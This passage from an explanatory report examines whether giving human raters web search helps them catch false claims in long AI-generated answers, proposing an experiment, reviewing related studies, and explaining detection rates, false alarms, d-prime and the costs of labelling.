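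Careful raters can detect this problem by randomly checking accepted claims, as recommended earlier, both before and after training. If 3% of accepted claims are false before training, samples of about 750 claims each would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. At $2 a claim, the two samples would cost about $3,000, but the real cost would be higher because these raters have to find errors that a search has already missed.

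## Testing whether search access catches more errors

Developers who give raters search access assume that it helps them find errors in long answers. The evidence so far mostly concerns news stories, trick claims and single sentences. An experiment with long model answers would test the assumption directly and would not be especially difficult or expensive, but nobody seems to have published one with all the necessary parts.

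### The experiment that would answer the question

Take 60 long answers with about 35 claims each. Forty of them contain three false claims each, in places the researchers know. The other 20 are clean controls, in which careful checkers have found no errors. The researchers assign raters at random to one of three groups:

- no search, in which raters see only the answer;
- free search, in which they can look up whatever they like;
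- supplied evidence, in which they see retrieved passages beside each claim but no verdict or explanation.

Every rater gets the same 20 minutes per answer, including the time they spend searching and reading. Without this limit, raters with search could catch more errors just because they worked longer. The limit also means the results account for claims that raters don't get to check because they spent the time searching.

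Raters mark each claim they believe is false. The *detection rate* is the share of known errors they mark, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims they mark. "I found no evidence" needs a separate label and count.

The answers should also include invented details that no reliable page mentions, such as the stationmaster's bees, to show whether search leads raters to accept them. To measure circular confirmation, the researchers could add a page that repeats the invention for half of these details. They should add these pages only to a saved copy of the search results, because a false page on the live web could mislead readers and end up in a future model's training data.

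People don't always use the tools they are given. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants abandoned a search button that opened DuckDuckGo Lite and went to Google instead. The researchers then pointed the button at Google's "web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and used a browser extension to record the pages people visited. A rating experiment needs a similar log, partly to show how many people in the no-search group searched anyway. The main comparison should keep everyone in their assigned group, because dropping people who ignored the search button would leave a more diligent search group.

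If the true detection rates were 40% without search and 55% with it, about 170 independent judgements of known errors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judgements by the same rater or on the same answer aren't independent, so the experiment needs more than that. With four raters per answer in each group, the 40 faulty answers give 480 judgements per group. The whole experiment takes 720 readings, or 240 hours, which costs $12,000 at $50 an hour.

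### The studies that come closest

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a similar design on short answers. They randomly assigned 560 people to see answers alone, answers with three fixed Google results, or answers with a search bar. Each person rated nine answers, each two or three sentences long, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were correct, three contained a minor planted error, and three contained a major one.

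| What participants had | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search significantly lowered the ratings of false answers. People who searched for themselves also rated correct answers higher, but people given fixed results did not. The researchers suspect that people distrust a system that supplies evidence for its own answer. Because supplied evidence and free search can affect ratings of true claims differently, the experiment needs a group for each.

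This is good evidence that search can help, although the conditions were favourable. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. The search bar came with a query already typed in, and participants left it unchanged 97% of the time, so their own wording could rarely make the results worse. Even then, the average rating for a minor error was 3.42, on the accurate side of the scale. Average ratings don't show how many people caught each error, and the researchers did not hold time equal between the groups.

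*CANDY* (2025) compares people's accuracy in judging Chinese misinformation with GPT-4o's help alone and with web retrieval added, using 12 people at each of four education levels. Adding retrieval raised accuracy at every level, by an average of 1.8 points on questions from before the model's training cut-off and 3.6 points on later ones. These accuracy figures don't show whether people caught more false claims or accepted more true ones.

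The materials in *U-Lens* (2026) are closer to a rater's work. Participants read long answers that contained the model's own errors, chose a limited number of statements to verify, and prepared the text for a teammate. But the researchers deliberately left out nearly flawless answers, so the set has no clean answers to use as controls.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Suppose search access raises the share of false claims that raters catch from 40% to 55%, but also raises the share of true claims they wrongly flag from 10% to 20%. Accuracy could then rise or fall, depending on how many of the claims are false.

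| Share of claims that are false | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% | 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 80% = 67.5% |
| A tenth | 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85% | 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 80% = 77.5% |

The raters behave identically in both rows. If $q$ is the share of claims that are false, search improves accuracy when

$$0.15\,q > 0.10\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 40%. Many experiments make half their claims false, so they could report an improvement from a tool that would lower accuracy on ordinary answers.

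Search may be worth using even if it lowers accuracy. In an answer with 32 true claims and 3 false ones, raters with search catch 1.65 errors on average instead of 1.2, and reject 6.4 true claims instead of 3.2. They therefore reject about seven more true claims for each extra error they catch. That may be a good trade for medical advice, where a second rater can review the rejected claims, but a bad one for a reward that penalises the model for every rejection.

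The two rates also help to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. A rater can catch more errors simply by rejecting more claims. Psychologists often measure the ability to tell two kinds of item apart with $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without search, $d'$ is $-0.25 - (-1.28) = 1.03$. With search it is $0.13 - (-0.84) = 0.97$. In this example, search has made raters more suspicious without making them any better at telling true claims from false ones. On the standard assumptions behind $d'$, raters without search who were willing to reject 20% of true claims would catch about 57% of the errors, slightly more than the raters with search.

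The shift can also go the other way. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, search made people more likely to believe both true and false news.

### When experts supply the reference labels

Calculating both rates requires knowing which claims are false. Researchers usually rely on human judgments for this, as Jain and colleagues did with the majority verdicts of trained raters. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such labels are for long, technical text.

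The participants were PhD students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Deep-research systems, which search the web at length and then write a report, answered the questions. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims in each against the published literature. The students knew that some claims were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

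The researchers made the false test claims by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes that such systems make. They then confirmed by hand that each change had introduced an error.

| Mistake imitated | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Credits one finding about antibiotic resistance to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper | Swaps the two papers |
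| Misread evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria | One in every 300 |
| Overgeneralisation | Persistence was among the factors linked to language learners' listening scores | It was the primary factor, and motivation and age mattered little |

For the true test claims, they chose narrow, cited statements, such as a single statistic. A language model checked that the source supported each one, and a person confirmed it.

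The experts, who were working in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of these claims, 120 were false and 23 were true, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The experts made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of those could have been true claims wrongly rejected, so the experts missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%.

### Letting a checker challenge the labels

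Huang and colleagues responded by making the labels open to revision. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. An automatic checker judges every claim and gives its reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict and its evidence as a challenge.
3. An expert compares the challenge with the case for the current label, and changes the label if the challenge is stronger.
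4. The researchers then score the checker against the revised labels.

They ran three rounds, each with a stronger checker.

| Round | Hidden claims labelled correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First challenge | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second challenge | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third challenge | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

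In the first challenge, the experts used the checker's arguments to correct 32 of the 40 labels that they had wrong and the checker had right. They kept 19 of the 23 labels that they had right and the checker had wrong. They over-relied on the checker much less than crowdworkers did on ChatGPT's explanations, probably because they knew the subject and had already formed a view. Together, the experts and the checker were right on 80.4% of the claims, compared with 72.7% for the checker alone.

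The expert and the checker were both wrong on another 16 claims, and those labels stayed wrong because labels were reviewed only when the two disagreed. The study also had no group of experts who reconsidered their verdicts without seeing the checker's arguments, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Older test sets have label problems too. The researchers ran their best checker on ExpertQA, a set of expert-labelled model answers, and took 30 claims on which the checker disagreed with the labels. Experts who saw neither the label nor the checker's verdict agreed with the checker on 28.

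In an experiment on search, the checker in this procedure may rely on the same mistaken page as the raters in the search group, because it also searches the web. If an expert then accepts the checker's challenge, the claim will be mislabelled and those raters will be scored as correct. A better version would let the raters bring the challenges. When a rater in any group rejects a claim that the researchers had labelled true, an expert would review the rater's reasons without knowing the rater's group. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the claims that everyone accepted, since those produce no challenges.

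### The cost of checking everything

DeepFact's collection of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. Even so, the researchers checked only a sample from each report. In Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, OpenAI's research reports averaged 109 pairs of a claim and a cited source, and Qwen's averaged 117. Web-searching raters needed 2.4 minutes per sentence, and at that rate checking 109 pairs would take more than four hours.

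Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, report how long an exhaustive check takes. Two annotators with master's degrees and fact-checking experience reviewed 20 complete records of research agents at work. They judged every planned action and every claim, about 8,800 units. One pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per unit.

Before discussing their verdicts, the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

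$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both annotators accept 90% of the units, for example, they agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ by chance. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean they agreed on about 97% of the units.

High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right. In a pilot for DeepFact, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. The annotators in the agent audit later reached full agreement (a kappa of 1) by discussing every disagreement, but that shows only that they settled on the same answers.

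The audit was also fast because the annotators checked most units against the agent's record and the pages it had retrieved. Searching the open web for all 8,800 units at 2.4 minutes each would take 352 hours.

The 60 answers in the proposed experiment contain about 2,100 claims. Two independent passes on the open web would take 168 hours and cost $8,400, in addition to the $12,000 for the raters. At DeepFact's 25 minutes per claim, a single pass would take 875 hours, so the developer would do better to choose subjects that are easier to check.

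### Planted errors and natural ones

When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and what the correct version was. Findeis and colleagues, for example, could change a number in an answer and know that the changed version was less accurate. DeepFact shows that planted errors can also be hard to catch.

However, researchers who plant errors control how hard the errors are to detect, and could make detection look good or bad by choosing major or minor ones. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people without search gave minor errors an average rating of 3.66 and major ones 3.01.

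Planted errors may also exaggerate the benefit of search. If a researcher changes the bridge's opening year from 1890 to 1893, probably no page gives 1893, and almost any search will expose the error. But if a model learned the wrong year, 1887, from a tourist site, a rater's search can turn up the same site and seem to confirm the error. To test how well raters catch errors like this, researchers need to plant some mistakes that already appear on the web.

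Errors that remain after training could be harder still. Suppose raters catch 80% of one kind of error and 20% of another, and a model starts with equal numbers of each. Raters catch half of them. If training then removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them, a fifth of the easy ones and four-fifths of the hard ones remain. Raters now catch only

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

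of the remaining errors, while a test with planted errors in the original mix would still report 50%. These numbers are invented, and no study here has measured the gap for raters who search.

Natural errors avoid this problem, but nobody has a complete list of them. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), human annotators marked errors that conflict with a given source text. The researchers then asked a language model to suggest more errors and reviewed its suggestions by hand. The count rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the annotators had missed nearly a quarter of the known errors. If a rater finds an error that is missing from the list, it counts as a false alarm. If search helps raters find such errors, an incomplete list will make search look worse than it is.

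Unchecked text also makes a poor control. In DeepFact, about 135 (27%) of the test claims that the researchers had not deliberately falsified were unsupported, more than the 120 they had falsified.

The experiment should therefore use both planted and natural errors and report them separately. A good source of natural errors is answers that ordinary raters approved but a slower review later found to be wrong. If search helps only with the planted errors, the developer has learned that it helps raters catch altered details but not the mistakes that remain after training.

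### Checklist for a claim that search improved rating

1. Did raters have to find the errors in long answers, or did the tool show them one sentence at a time?

2. What did the comparison group have? If everyone could search, the result measures the benefit of supplied evidence, not of search.

3. Did the researchers assign raters at random and account for those who dropped out?

4. Did every group have the same time per answer and the same pay? If not, search may get the credit for longer work.

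5. Does the report give errors caught and true claims rejected separately? If it gives only accuracy, find out what share of the claims were false and what a rater would have scored by accepting or rejecting everything.

6. Where did the errors come from? For planted errors, look for some that real web pages repeat. For natural ones, ask how the researchers looked for errors that their first check had missed.

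7. Who decided the reference labels, and how? Be wary if they relied on the same search results as the raters.

8. Did the test include plausible details that no reliable source confirms, and what did raters do with them?

9. How many different answers and raters does the result rest on? A thousand judgements of ten answers may depend heavily on those ten.

10. Did the benefit last once raters had practice?
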